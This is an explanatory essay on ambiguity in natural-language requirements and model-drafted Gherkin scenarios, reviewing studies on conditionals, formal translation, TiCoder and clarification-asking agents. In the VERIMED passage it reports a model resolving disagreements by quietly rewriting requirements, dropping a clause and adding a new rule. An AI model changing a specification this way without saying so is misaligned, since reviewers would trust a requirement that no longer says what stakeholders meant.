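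A grammar checker would miss some ambiguities because seeing them takes knowledge of the setting. Anyone can see that "show the weather for the next 24 hours" might mean a forecast or a display that runs for a day, and the context usually settles it. "Generate a dial tone" seems to have only one meaning, and does within one country, but national standards for dial tones differ. Kamsties and colleagues cite a requirements document with 4 ambiguities in the language itself and 54 that only someone who knew the setting could see.

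Translating the requirements into a formal language, as is usually advised, removes the ambiguity because every formula has exactly one meaning, but the translator has to choose that meaning. If the translator doesn't notice the choice, the result may be what Kamsties and colleagues call "unambiguously wrong". The mistake is then harder to find, because the customer's experts often can't read the formal version well enough to see that it differs from what they meant.

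A step definition, the code behind a sentence, can hide a choice in the same way. For "the water level remains above 100 metres", the programmer must choose whether to check the minimum level, the mean or something else. The tank's owner sees the same English sentence whichever the programmer chooses.

Kamsties and colleagues also report experiments with students at two German universities. Students who built a formal model from a requirements document noticed 9% of its ambiguities while doing so. Teams of three inspectors, spending a total of four and a half hours, found 18% with a general checklist of ambiguity types and 25% with a checklist adapted to the domain. The students who built models still interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly, so people apparently choose the intended reading most of the time, even though they seldom notice that there is another.

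### What "if" and "when" leave open

Almost every specification has conditions, and a condition can be read in two ways. The refund rule from the EARS table is an example: "When a customer asks for a refund within 30 days of delivery, the refund agent shall return the price to the card that paid." Here P is a request within 30 days and Q is the refund. If P is only sufficient for Q, the rule is P ⇒ Q (if P, then Q). If P is also necessary, the rule is P ⇔ Q (Q if and only if P).

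| Request within 30 days? | Refund? | P only sufficient | P also necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | allowed | allowed |
| yes | no | forbidden | forbidden |
| no | yes | allowed | forbidden |
| no | no | allowed | allowed |

The two readings differ only when the agent refunds a customer who made no request within the 30 days, such as a loyal customer it refunds on day 45.

Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, asked 104 people who write, check or implement requirements to interpret 12 English sentences each. Four sentences came from a Mercedes-Benz document about an automatic car door, and four from NASA and European Space Agency documents. The other four had the same wording as the car-door sentences but with abstract names such as "event A". Each set of four used "if", "when", "while" and "after" once. Respondents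 chose answers to two questions about each sentence: what happens if the condition does not occur, and when the response happens relative to the condition. This gave 1,248 answers to each question.

In 51% of the answers, respondents said the sentence did not define what happens when the condition is not met, so they read the condition as only sufficient. In 46.9%, they said the response does not happen, so they read the condition as necessary too. In the remaining 2.1%, they said the response happens anyway, an option the researchers had included to catch careless reading. On one "if" sentence, 80% of respondents read the condition as only sufficient, but on the others they split fairly evenly.

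People disagreed even when the subject was familiar. When the sentences were about a car door, 54.3% of answers treated the condition as necessary. When the same sentences used abstract names, 55% treated it as only sufficient. Knowing how a car door should work seems to have made people slightly more willing to read a rule as complete.

According to Fischbach and colleagues, the EARS guidelines recommend reading a condition as both sufficient and necessary. A reader who follows the guidelines will conclude that the refund rule forbids a payment on day 45, but about half of the survey's answers suggest that other readers would not. An automated test that generates only orders inside the 30 days treats the condition as only sufficient, and people may not notice.

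Respondents also disagreed about timing. They placed the response at the same time as the condition in 29.8% of answers, immediately after it in 20.1% and at some later point in 37.1%. In the other 13%, they said the order did not matter. Word choice strongly affected the answers. For two of the three "while" sentences, 84 and 73 of the 104 respondents said the condition and response happen together. For "after", almost nobody said this, but respondents were divided between "immediately" and "later".

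Respondents did not clearly agree on the meaning of "when" in any of the three sentences that used it. For one of them, 34 people chose the same time, 43 chose immediately after, 19 chose some later point, and 8 thought the order was irrelevant. Two respondents picked at random would disagree 69% of the time. More than half of the respondents gave the same pair of answers to the two questions for only 2 of the 12 sentences.

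Temporal logic can express these differences exactly. If □ means "always", ○ means "at the next moment" and ◇ means "at some later moment", the three timings are:

- **Same time**: □(P ⇒ Q)
- **Immediately after**: □(P ⇒ ○Q)
- **At some later point**: □(P ⇒ ◇Q)

To make P necessary as well, Fischbach and colleagues add □(¬P ⇒ ¬◇Q), where ¬ means "not". They explain this as meaning that if P does not occur, Q never does either. But the formula is much too strong. Suppose nobody is asking for a refund at eight in the morning. P is then false, so the formula rules out every later refund. If a customer asks at nine, □(P ⇒ ◇Q) requires a refund that the other formula has already ruled out. The owner presumably wants to rule out refunds only until someone asks for one. The mistake does not affect the survey, because respondents saw only plain-language options, but it shows that a precise formula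 can differ from the English explanation beside it.

### The same questions about When and Then

In the refund scenario, the When line is the customer's request for a refund. It can be read as meaning that a request is enough to justify a refund, or that a request is also required. If a courier reports crushing a parcel and the agent refunds the customer before any complaint arrives, the refund is acceptable under the first reading but unauthorised under the second. Running the scenario does not settle which reading is right, because the step definition always sends the request and never checks what the agent does without one.

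The word "Then" does not specify how soon the money must arrive. The code checks the card once, after the agent has finished. An agent that puts the refund into tonight's batch of payments would fail, though the owner might be happy with it. If the refund could arrive "at some later point", no test could establish that an agent had failed, because an agent that has not paid when the test ends might still pay afterwards. The owner therefore needs to set a deadline, such as two working days.

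Fischbach and colleagues did not test Gherkin, so it is unclear how well their figures apply to it. Gherkin's keywords put the event before the result, so fewer readers probably think that both happen at once. But the format doesn't indicate whether the result can happen without the event. The respondents were also unusual, since 94% were not native English speakers and 94% worked in Germany. Fischbach and colleagues say that non-native readers are the norm for English requirements, but they want a separate study of native speakers.

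They recommend that authors always state what should happen when the condition is absent, for instance with an "else" clause. In the refund file, this means adding a scenario in which no customer has asked for anything and another for a late order. They also suggest that test-generation tools show people the negative case and ask whether it is valid.

### Ambiguous documents and failed projects

Researchers who traced real defects back to their causes found surprisingly few that came from ambiguous requirements, even though requirements can be misread in many ways.

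The best-documented example is a data-processing system that de Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) describe in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*. The project was estimated at 10,000 hours but used more than 40,000. It began in December 2007 and ended in May 2009, after independent testers had found over 100 blocking defects. The contractor was convinced that unclear requirements were an important cause.

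De Bruijn and Dekkers gave a sample of 102 of the 279 requirements to three experienced professionals who knew nothing about the project. Each spent two and a half days writing down what every requirement meant. When the three compared their interpretations, they agreed on 36 requirements. Of the other 66, which were ambiguous to this panel, 41 had two interpretations and 25 had three.

The two researchers then analysed 40 of the most serious issues that the testers had reported:

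| Cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Incorrect implementation | 27 |
| Missing requirement | 5 |
| Feature present, but testers did not find it | 3 |
| Not reproducible | 3 |
| Ambiguous requirement | 1 |
| Request for a new feature | 1 |

The single ambiguous requirement was that the system process batches of data "within a reasonable time frame", and developers and testers had different ideas of what was reasonable. Fixing it took about 550 hours, or roughly 2% of the overrun.

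De Bruijn and Dekkers counted an issue as a case of ambiguity only if the software satisfied one valid reading of the requirement and the testers had rejected the software because of another. This test is strict, but their choice of issues favoured finding ambiguity because they deliberately included the five that looked most likely to involve it.

The figure for incorrect implementation is less reliable. Of those 27 issues, 13 were re-examined, and 9 of the 13 had no requirement behind them. The contractor had accepted the testers' complaints as reasonable. If the same proportion held for all 27, about 19 would concern wishes that nobody had written down, and missing requirements would be the most common cause.

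Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues examined a successful project with 205 requirements in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (2013). They attributed only 3 of 100 defects to ambiguity and estimated that all three were cheap to repair, according to Ribeiro's *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (2016).

Ribeiro objects that both teams relied on random samples, which may miss a rare but expensive misreading. The objection is fair, because de Bruijn and Dekkers examined the five suspicious issues but only 35 of the other 104, so each of those 104 had about a two-in-three chance of being missed. Ribeiro therefore looked for ambiguities that people tend not to notice, such as a misplaced "only" or a plural that could apply to a group or to each of its members. Three specifications contained, on average, one such case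 every 15 pages. Ribeiro then showed the potentially most damaging cases to the chief requirements engineer of each project. None had caused expensive damage, because the engineers had all read them the same way without noticing the other reading.

*The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* (Ribeiro and Berry, 2020) concludes that a serious requirements process leads everyone to the same reading, whether or not they are aware of it. That seems plausible for these three projects, though a chief engineer cannot report a misunderstanding nobody has discovered. The engineers in the water-tank example also agreed.

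Experiments with people working alone are less reassuring. In *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality*, Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024) asked 25 participants from industry and universities to turn four requirements into diagrams of the things mentioned and the links between them. One requirement was clear, one used the passive voice, one contained an ambiguous pronoun and one had both defects. The participants were not allowed to talk to each other.

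Style guides warn against both ambiguous pronouns and the passive voice, but their effects were very different. According to the study's statistical model, a requirement with an ambiguous pronoun leads to more wrong links than a clear one in 44.6% of cases and to fewer in 5.2%. For the passive voice, the figures were 11.5% and 10.5%, so it had almost no effect on wrong links, though it did make people somewhat more likely to leave links out. Frattini and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which students misinterpreted 20% to 37% of ambiguous pronouns while translating requirements into formal models.

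The refund file could easily contain such a pronoun: "If the item came with a free gift, the customer must return it unopened." "It" could be the item or the gift. Repeating the noun removes the ambiguity. *TAPHSIR* cites one estimate that up to 20% of industrial requirements may contain an ambiguous pronoun.

These results are compatible with the studies of whole projects. A person working alone from a sentence often misreads it, but a project has colleagues, customers and testers who can correct the mistake before it becomes expensive.

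### When an agent reads alone

The contractor in the failed project knew from the start that the requirements were unclear. It held 180 hours of workshops with the customer and wrote an elaborate design. This is how people normally deal with unclear requests. In *Demystifying Feature Requests* (2025), every interviewee said their first step was to ask clarifying questions. An agent can ask questions too, but it first has to detect that a sentence has two readings, which people often fail to do.

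An agent may not need to ask what a sentence means if it picks the same reading as everyone else. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so an agent will probably read most sentences in the usual way. This protects the owner only if the shop uses words in the usual way. Suppose the file promises refunds "within two working days" and the staff work on Saturdays. If a customer asks for a refund on Friday, the owner expects it to be paid by Monday, but an agent that counts only weekdays has until Tuesday. A new employee would learn in the first week that the shop counts Saturdays, but an agent that knows only the file would not.

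Separate readers also give a project a chance to discover a disagreement. The testers of the failed project worked from the original requirements and had little contact with the developers, so they could report a difference in interpretation as a defect. But if one model both writes the step definitions and runs the refund desk, it may misread a sentence the same way in both roles. The steps would then pass even though the model hadn't cheated.

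De Bruijn and Dekkers speculate that ambiguity may do more harm in a document that people consider good, because developers would be less inclined to question it and problems would be more likely to go unnoticed. This matters more now that models draft specifications in smooth, confident prose. The failed project's requirements were so obviously unclear that people asked about them, but they might not ask about a fluent draft with the same gaps in meaning.

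But models also make it much faster to check for ambiguity by comparing interpretations. Kamsties and colleagues say the most effective way to find ambiguities is to ask several stakeholders to interpret a requirement and then compare their answers. They considered this practical only for small sets of requirements because it takes so much of people's time, but a model can interpret the same sentence five times in a minute.

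### Comparing formal translations with a solver

In May 2026, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, presented a system called VERIMED that does this for medical devices. It translates each requirement into logic several times and uses an SMT solver to compare the translations. An SMT solver is a program that either finds values that make a set of formulas true or proves that there are none. The procedure has five steps:

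1. The researchers set up a list of variables that every translation must use, such as a temperature or whether an alarm is active. They also write down background facts, for example that a flow rate cannot be negative. Call these facts C.
2. A model translates the same sentence into logic five times. The researchers set its randomness high so that alternative readings have a chance to appear.
3. The solver compares the translations in pairs. For translations a and b, it looks for a situation that satisfies C ∧ a ∧ ¬b, meaning that the facts hold and a allows something that b forbids. It then looks for the reverse, C ∧ b ∧ ¬a. If neither exists, a and b are equivalent. If one does exist, the solver returns it as an example.
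4. The model receives the examples and rewrites the English sentence to settle them. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until all the translations agree.
5. A person reviews the rewritten sentence and can edit it.

One requirement is that the temperature of the dialysis fluid must be within 33 to 40°C. A translation might be 33 < t < 40, which excludes the end points, or 33 ≤ t ≤ 40, which includes them. The solver returns t = 33, which the second formula allows and the first forbids. For "within 30 days" in the refund rule, the solver might likewise return an order that arrived exactly 30 days ago. An owner could say what should happen to that order without reading the formulas, although people can misjudge the cases they are shown.

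Hall and Eiers tried this on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, and VERIMED flagged 12 of them (18.8%). One pair of requirements limited air in the blood line to 0.2 mL for flows of 0 to 200 mL/min and to 0.3 mL for flows of 200 to 400 mL/min, so either limit might apply at exactly 200. The rewritten sentences put 200 in the lower range. After rewriting, the translations of all 64 requirements agreed.

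The list of flagged requirements is more useful than the number of readings given for each. The paper reports 14 different translations of one requirement, which is impossible with the five samples it describes.

Agreement between the translations shows that the model now reads the sentence consistently, but not that it reads it as the stakeholders intended. One requirement originally had a pump deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The model changed this to "at exactly the set rate", dropping the volume. Another requirement prohibited starting the blood pump once staff had confirmed that the dialyser was empty. The new version also prohibits the pump from continuing to run, which may be sensible but is a new rule. In both cases, the model removed the disagreement by changing the requirement, and a reviewer would notice only by comparing the new version with the original.

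Five samples can also miss a reading that the model produces only occasionally. Suppose it takes one reading 90% of the time and the intended one 10% of the time. The chance that all five samples show the common reading is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 30 samples, this falls to about 4%. But more samples won't help if the model never produces the intended reading. If it assumed the minimum level of the water tank every time, the solver would correctly find all the translations equivalent, and the pumps would still be dangerous.

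The form of the translations can also hide disagreements. Hall and Eiers describe encoding conditional requirements as P ⇒ Q. If every translation uses this form, the solver has no P ⇔ Q version to compare it with. For example, the rewritten requirement about fluid temperature requires bypass mode to be active if the temperature is outside its limits, but leaves open whether the machine may also enter bypass mode for another reason. VERIMED counts this sentence as clear, though the people in Fischbach's survey would probably disagree about what it means.

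VERIMED also handles timing poorly, because its formulas describe the machine's current state. It can only approximate a requirement that a pump stop and stay stopped, and it cannot compare "immediately" with "at some later point", a distinction practitioners often disagreed on. Hall and Eiers acknowledge this limit, and also that they do not directly measure whether a translation matches the intended meaning.

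Samples can disagree in ways that don't matter to the people concerned. The owner of the refund shop, for example, may not care whether day 30 counts. A model can also produce different formulas by mistake when the sentence is clear. A flagged sentence is therefore worth asking someone about, but the flag doesn't prove that stakeholders read the sentence differently.

If a model makes the same misreading every time, comparing readings will reveal it only when the readers have different knowledge. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) partly meets this need by picking out terms that might be ambiguous, then testing whether interpretations of the requirement differ when the domain knowledge varies. For the refund rule, one reader could have the courier's manual, another the shop's accounts and a third the correspondence with past customers.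 The reader with the accounts might notice that the shop has always refunded postage on faulty goods, which would raise the question of whether "the price" includes postage. But if none of these documents show the shop's practice, only the owner or the staff can explain it.

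## Scenarios drafted by a model and confirmed by a person

The owner of the refund shop may never write a scenario, because it is easier to type "customers can return things within 30 days", let a model turn that into a page of Gherkin, and read the result. Spec Kit works roughly this way, and it is now common for a model to draft the specification and a person to approve it.

A person checking a draft can spot a wrong scenario more easily than a missing one. Suppose the model returns five scenarios. Four describe ordinary refunds and refusals, and in the fifth the shop keeps 10% of the price as a restocking fee. The owner never wanted a fee and deletes that scenario at once. None of the five mentions gift cards, but the owner will notice this only if they happen to think of gift cards while reading.

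### Gherkin from food-safety law

Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025), in *From Law to Gherkin*, had two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, turn 30 provisions of food-safety law into Gherkin, which gave 60 specifications. Ten software engineering students at the University of Ottawa, from senior undergraduates to final-year doctoral students, rated 12 specifications each, so every specification had two raters. They used five-point scales:

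| Criterion | Top rating | Second-highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the provision | 75% | 20% |
| Clarity | 90% | 10% |
| Completeness | 75% | 19% |
| One purpose per scenario | 82% | 12% |
| Time saved, in the rater's opinion | 68% | 24% |

The two models' ratings did not differ reliably. The written comments were more critical than the ratings, and 64 of the 105 pointed out a problem. Raters complained 25 times that something was missing: a step in 13 comments, a whole requirement in eight, and a variant, such as a type of meat, in four. Another 16 comments were about content with no basis in the law.

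One provision tells inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20°C. The model wrote one scenario in which the liquid really is at 20°C and another in which the system shows a warning and blocks measurement at any other temperature. Both raters objected to the warning, which the law does not mention. One added that calculating what the volume would be at 20°C would be more practical. Another provision requires the words "Imported by" or "Imported for", in English and French, before the name of a Canadian company on certain foreign foods. The draft required the name but left out the words, and both raters noticed a problem.

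The raters could notice omissions because they could compare the draft with the legal provision clause by clause. The shop owner can compare it only with a one-line request and whatever comes to mind. The raters may still have missed some omissions, and because the researchers had no answer key, their results cannot include anything both raters overlooked. The raters were not lawyers or food-safety specialists, although the researchers could help them interpret the law.

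Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious kind of error. A system built from an incomplete draft can pass every test and then fail a real inspection. They think reviewers spot invented content more easily because people expect models to make things up.

### One scenario for each user story

*Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei, March 2026) reports a larger study with more experienced raters. The researchers collected 500 user stories from four products of the software company IntelligenceBank. A user story is a sentence saying who wants a feature and why. Each story came with a longer description of the requirements. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini each wrote a scenario for every story.

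Six senior testers, each with more than ten years of experience, rated 600 of the scenarios from 1 to 5. Claude 3 averaged 4.06, GPT-4 3.79 and Gemini 3.39. The two testers rating each scenario disagreed in only 65 cases, which a moderator settled. But a different pair rated each model, so a strict pair could have lowered one model's average. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that the testers found the drafts fairly good than that Claude 3 wrote the best ones.

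The testers had no opportunity to report missing scenarios. The prompt asked for exactly one scenario about the most important "happy path", a case in which everything goes well. In the study's main example, a content manager shares a file with someone outside the company and sets a date when access ends, which the description requires to be in the future. The scenario written by the company's own staff uses a valid date, so a system that also accepted yesterday's date would pass. A tester could reasonably give such a scenario a 5 because it covers the happy path well.

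The study also varied what the models had to work from. For this part, another model, DeepSeek, did the rating:

| Model | Story and description | Description only | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.63 | 4.35 | 3.33 |
| Claude 3 | 4.18 | 3.99 | 3.16 |
| Gemini | 4.17 | 4.07 | 3.37 |

DeepSeek's scores are not very stable. In an earlier part of the study, it gave GPT-4's scenarios for 200 of these stories an average of 3.55, with the same prompt and settings. Even if the other 300 had all received a perfect 5, the average for the 500 would have been only 4.42, so DeepSeek must have judged similar work differently the second time to reach 4.63. The drop in scores when models are given only the story is still believable, because it is large for all three models and has an obvious cause. For example, the description of the file-sharing feature requires a notification 24 hours before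 access ends, but the story doesn't mention this, and no model could work out the 24 hours from it.

All three models are now old, and current ones surely write better Gherkin, but they still have no access to details that nobody has given them. The shop owner's request is much more like a user story than a full description, so good ratings for drafts based on laws or detailed descriptions may not apply to the refund file.

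### Scoring a draft before any code exists

Lahiri calls translating informal wishes into checkable specifications "intent formalization". The specification may be a handful of tests, a condition that every output must satisfy, or a complete description from which a tool generates the program. Models already do this well enough to be useful. In a collection of hundreds of real bugs from Java projects, conditions written by models caught one in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. They missed the rest, so it would help to know how good a draft is before relying on it.

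In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) used known good outputs to estimate a specification's soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if it accepts all of these outputs, and its completeness is the share of altered outputs it rejects. The tester supplies the outputs directly, so no program has to exist yet.

The "common elements" specification that GPT-4 wrote and reviewers labelled strong shows how the scoring works. It requires only that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none appear twice. In one example, the lists are [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], and the right result is [4, 5]. In the table, the altered outputs [4], [5] and [6] come from the paper, and the other two are invented.

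| Output | All elements in both lists? | No repeats? | Specification's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] (correct) | yes | yes | accept |
| [4] | yes | yes | accept |
| [5] | yes | yes | accept |
| [6] | no | yes | reject |
| [4, 5, 8] | no | yes | reject |
| [2, 4, 5] | no | yes | reject |

The specification accepts the correct output, so it is sound for this example. It rejects three of the five altered outputs, for a completeness score of 3/5 = 0.6, the same score Lahiri's tool gave it. It wrongly accepts the other two, and an empty list also passes, because the specification restricts what the result may contain but doesn't require it to contain anything.

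Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes the specification, so that an element must be in the result exactly when it is in both lists. The new specification rejects [4], [5] and the empty list, and scores 1. However, a score of 1 doesn't prove that a specification is complete. The faulty version would also have scored 1 if all five altered outputs had contained a number from outside the lists.

Lahiri applied the method to 64 of the 153 specifications in the same collection, since the tool could not yet handle the rest. With a few exceptions, specifications that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. At least two more of the "strong" ones turned out to have gaps. One, for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the answer be at least as large as every difference, so an answer of one billion would satisfy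 it for any list of small numbers.

The method can also reject a correct specification if an example is wrong. In one case, someone had recorded the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so the specification failed the soundness test.

The shop owner could use ten past refund requests and what the staff did about each. If a draft rejects one of those outcomes, either the draft is wrong or the staff made a mistake, and the owner can say which. But if none of the ten customers paid with a gift card, a draft can score perfectly on both soundness and completeness without covering gift cards.

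### Choosing between programs that disagree

A request can also have two meanings with no recorded example to decide between them. Lahiri's example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], most people would expect [1, 2, 3, 4], but someone who wants only the numbers that occur once would expect [1, 3, 4]. GPT-4 wrote a specification using the first meaning for a task that called for the second. The soundness test detected the mismatch because the correct outputs were already on record.

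When they aren't, someone has to ask the user. TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, chooses its questions by looking for disagreement between programs:

1. The user describes a function, and a model writes many candidate programs and possible tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output.
2. TiCoder runs every program on every test.
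3. For each test, it divides the number of programs in the smaller group (those that pass or those that fail) by the number in the larger group. A test that splits the programs in half scores 1, and a test on which they all agree scores 0.
4. It shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether the output is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined, the last for an input the function was never meant to handle.
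5. After a yes, it discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. After "undefined", it keeps them all.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 with the remaining programs, then returns them together with the tests the user approved.

Suppose the model writes four programs for the duplicates request:

| Program | Result for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Result for [7, 7, 8] |
|---|---|---|
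| A: keep the first copy | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [7, 8] |
| B: keep the last copy | [1, 3, 2, 4] | [7, 8] |
| C: keep one copy and sort | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [7, 8] |
| D: keep only numbers that occur once | [1, 3, 4] | [8] |

One proposed test is that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 2, 3, 4]. A and C pass while B and D fail, so it scores 2/2 = 1. Another is that [7, 7, 8] should give [8]. Only D passes, so it scores 1/3. TiCoder therefore asks about the first test. A user who wants D says no, which eliminates A and C. The second test now scores 1, because D passes and B fails. The user says yes, and only D is left.

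In a variant of the method, a user who rejects an output also supplies the correct one. If the user had answered the first question with "no, it should be [1, 3, 4]", that answer would also have eliminated B, and one question would have been enough.

TiCoder can choose only among the programs the model has written. If all of them kept one copy of each number in its original order, no test would distinguish them, and TiCoder would have no useful question to show the user. Similarly, if a model treated gift cards like any other payment, every candidate policy for the refund shop would send the money back to the customer, and the owner would never get a question about it. Comparing formal translations with a solver has the same weakness.

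A system can also show the user a complete statement of the request in a more precise language. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for programs that configure computers. Its system, Astrogator, uses queries that resemble English but have exact meanings. The user confirms the query, and a verifier checks the generated program against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier could prove 83% of the correct programs correct and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. The query still omits whatever the user didn't mention, so Councilman and colleagues expect it to allow programs that the user would not want. Their example is a request to create a file, which leaves open who should own the file and what it should contain.

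### A test with 15 programmers

In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of TiCoder with 15 programmers. Each person did three small tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task had five candidate programs, one correct and four with bugs that a model had introduced. Participants had to decide which program, if any, was correct. One assistant displayed all five programs. The two TiCoder versions first asked participants about two tests and discarded programs according to the answers.

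| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks whether each test should pass | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks for each test's output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Both kinds of question reduced mental load. Encouragingly, answering questions didn't noticeably slow people down, and the differences in time could easily be due to chance.

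The 84% is a striking result, but the study was very small, with each percentage based on about 15 judgements. Some of the improvement came from having fewer programs to choose from, because the researchers had picked tests that would eliminate one or two of the five. In a 2026 article, Lahiri calls the participants "professional developers", but at least nine of the 15 came from universities.

The participants also worked from a description someone else had written and could ask the interviewer what it meant, so the experiment measured how well tests help people judge code when the goal is clear. Shop owners often have a harder problem, because they may not have decided what they want.

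Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment in which a simulated user answered the questions by consulting a correct program. For one version of GPT-4, on a standard set of 164 programming problems, the first-choice program was correct 61% of the time without questions, 76% after one yes-or-no question and 79% after five. The abstract gives an average gain of 46 percentage points across all models when the user also corrects wrong outputs, but the detailed results average about 34. Real users would gain less, because they sometimes give wrong answers.

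### Approving too readily

A wrong answer in TiCoder removes every correct program, and people can easily give one. In one of the three tasks, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the output 0 correctly approved it, but when the assistant hid the output and asked for it, half the participants gave 3.

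Some of the people who approved the 0 would therefore probably have answered 3 if they had worked it out themselves. They either recognised that 0 was correct when they saw it or simply trusted it. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the mistake if the test had proposed 3.

But in another task, where the function was supposed to accept only lowercase letters, one proposed test had it accept "Hello_world", and everyone who judged that test rejected it. The missing 0 is easier to overlook than a capital H, which stands out to anyone who has just read "lowercase". The refund file could contain either kind of mistake. The owner will probably reject a refund of 400 euros for a 40-euro kettle, but may approve a scenario that refunds 40 euros when the customer paid 45 including postage.

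Psychologists call the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it automation bias. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites a study that classed 48.8% of programmers' actions in such work as biased. The study covered 15 types of bias, so the figure doesn't measure how often people approve drafts too readily. The studies of model-written Gherkin don't measure this either, because their raters were assigned to look for faults, and an owner who wants to open the shop on Monday has much less reason to look.

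A simple precaution is to hide the Then lines of a few scenarios and ask the owner what should happen. The owner will sometimes be wrong, judging by the 64% in the experiment, so when the owner's answer differs from the model's, it would be better to discuss the case than to discard anything automatically.

### Agents that ask before they build

TiCoder handles single functions. An agent that builds a whole system has to decide whether to ask anything at all, and in *Ambig-SWE*, models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. *ClarEval* (2026) creates unclear programming tasks by leaving something out, removing a constraint, or replacing a precise phrase with a vague one. For refunds, this could mean not mentioning gift cards, dropping the 30-day limit, or changing "30 days" to "a reasonable time". An agent is probably most likely to ask about the vague phrase, because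 it is the only one of the three problems that appears in the text.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents the most realistic test so far, with 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least 4,000 dollars. The agent gets an incomplete request and can question a simulated client for any number of rounds. Another model checks the client's replies for accuracy before the agent sees them. The agent must then build the software without further help.

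Li and colleagues measure understanding separately from building. After the interview, one copy of the agent builds the software, while another answers roughly five questions about what the client wanted. The copies can't communicate, so the builder can't get hints from the questions. The software must pass every test to count as a success.

| Model | Understanding | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 67% |
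| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 60% |

Among the nine models tested, those that understood more also passed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.89. Better interviews may not have caused the better software, since a more capable model would probably do better at both. Small gaps in understanding can still compound. If an agent had an independent 87.5% chance of understanding each of five requirements, it would understand all five only 0.875⁵ ≈ 51% of the time.

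These agents had instructions to ask about important details, so the results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted. The simulated client also knew every requirement and always had time to reply. GPT-6 Astra may have had a small advantage because the researchers used it to extract the requirements from the original conversations.

Those conversations also suggest that asking everything at the start has limits. In conversations where clients revealed requirements after their first request, an average of 69% of those requirements came out in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came later, when an agent that had stopped asking might already have been building. Clients may have formed some of these later requirements only after seeing early results.

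Answering questions also takes the user time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 underspecified programming tasks to find which kinds of missing information matter most to an agent's success. It concludes that extra questions can take up the user's effort without improving the result, because the answers may fill the agent's context with irrelevant material.

An agent should therefore ask only when the answer would change what it builds. Disagreement between sampled programs is a useful sign that a question may be needed, but asking whenever they disagree produces too many questions. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that an earlier system, ClarifyGPT, worked this way and asked many unnecessary questions. In the duplicates example, for instance, programs A and C differ only in the order of their results, and many users wouldn't care. *CONTRA* adds a step that filters out unnecessary questions,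 then uses each answer to decide what to ask next or whether to stop. In tests with agents built on four different models, it balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones better than the methods it was compared with.

For the refund shop, one question about gift cards settles 16 of the 32 situations if the answer is "always give store credit", while a question about how to phrase the confirmation email settles none.

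### Whether approval replaces the conversation

The people who developed BDD valued the conversation more than the file, so they would object that this arrangement omits the most important part. An owner who approves a draft alone never hears the tester ask when the 30 days begin. Rathnayake and colleagues also warn that teams may lose valuable conversations if models simply replace them.

The researchers' own data support the objection. In the raw record for the file-sharing feature, one employee asks whether the system should support time zones, and another replies that it should use UTC, the international standard time. The researchers removed such comments when they prepared the data, but the description they gave the models already included UTC. The models could write a good scenario partly because two employees had discussed time zones. If teams stop having these exchanges, their descriptions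 will become less detailed, and the drafts will probably get worse.

But Adzic's survey suggested that the conversation often doesn't happen anyway. If an owner doesn't care about examples, there may be no scenarios at all unless a model drafts them.

A draft can also make it easier for people to ask questions about a task. In the TiCoder study, one task involved an "increasing contiguous subsequence", and participants without tests had trouble phrasing their questions about it. One of them could explain the question only by making up a list of numbers as an example. Participants who had tests could use them to ask their questions.

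The objection is therefore convincing when owners approve a file without discussing it with anyone, but much less so when teams bring a draft to a meeting. The model can write the ordinary scenarios beforehand, which leaves more time for the difficult ones. In the meeting, someone can ask the owner to explain a few outcomes and write the reasons into the file for the agent. Someone should also ask which customers the draft doesn't mention, since the owner can't correct a scenario that the model never wrote.

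## How sentences become checks that run

After the owner of the refund shop approves a scenario, the test tool runs the code behind each sentence, called a step definition, which the owner usually can't read. If the code doesn't match its sentence, the step can still pass, and the results won't show the mismatch.

### Two checks behind one sentence

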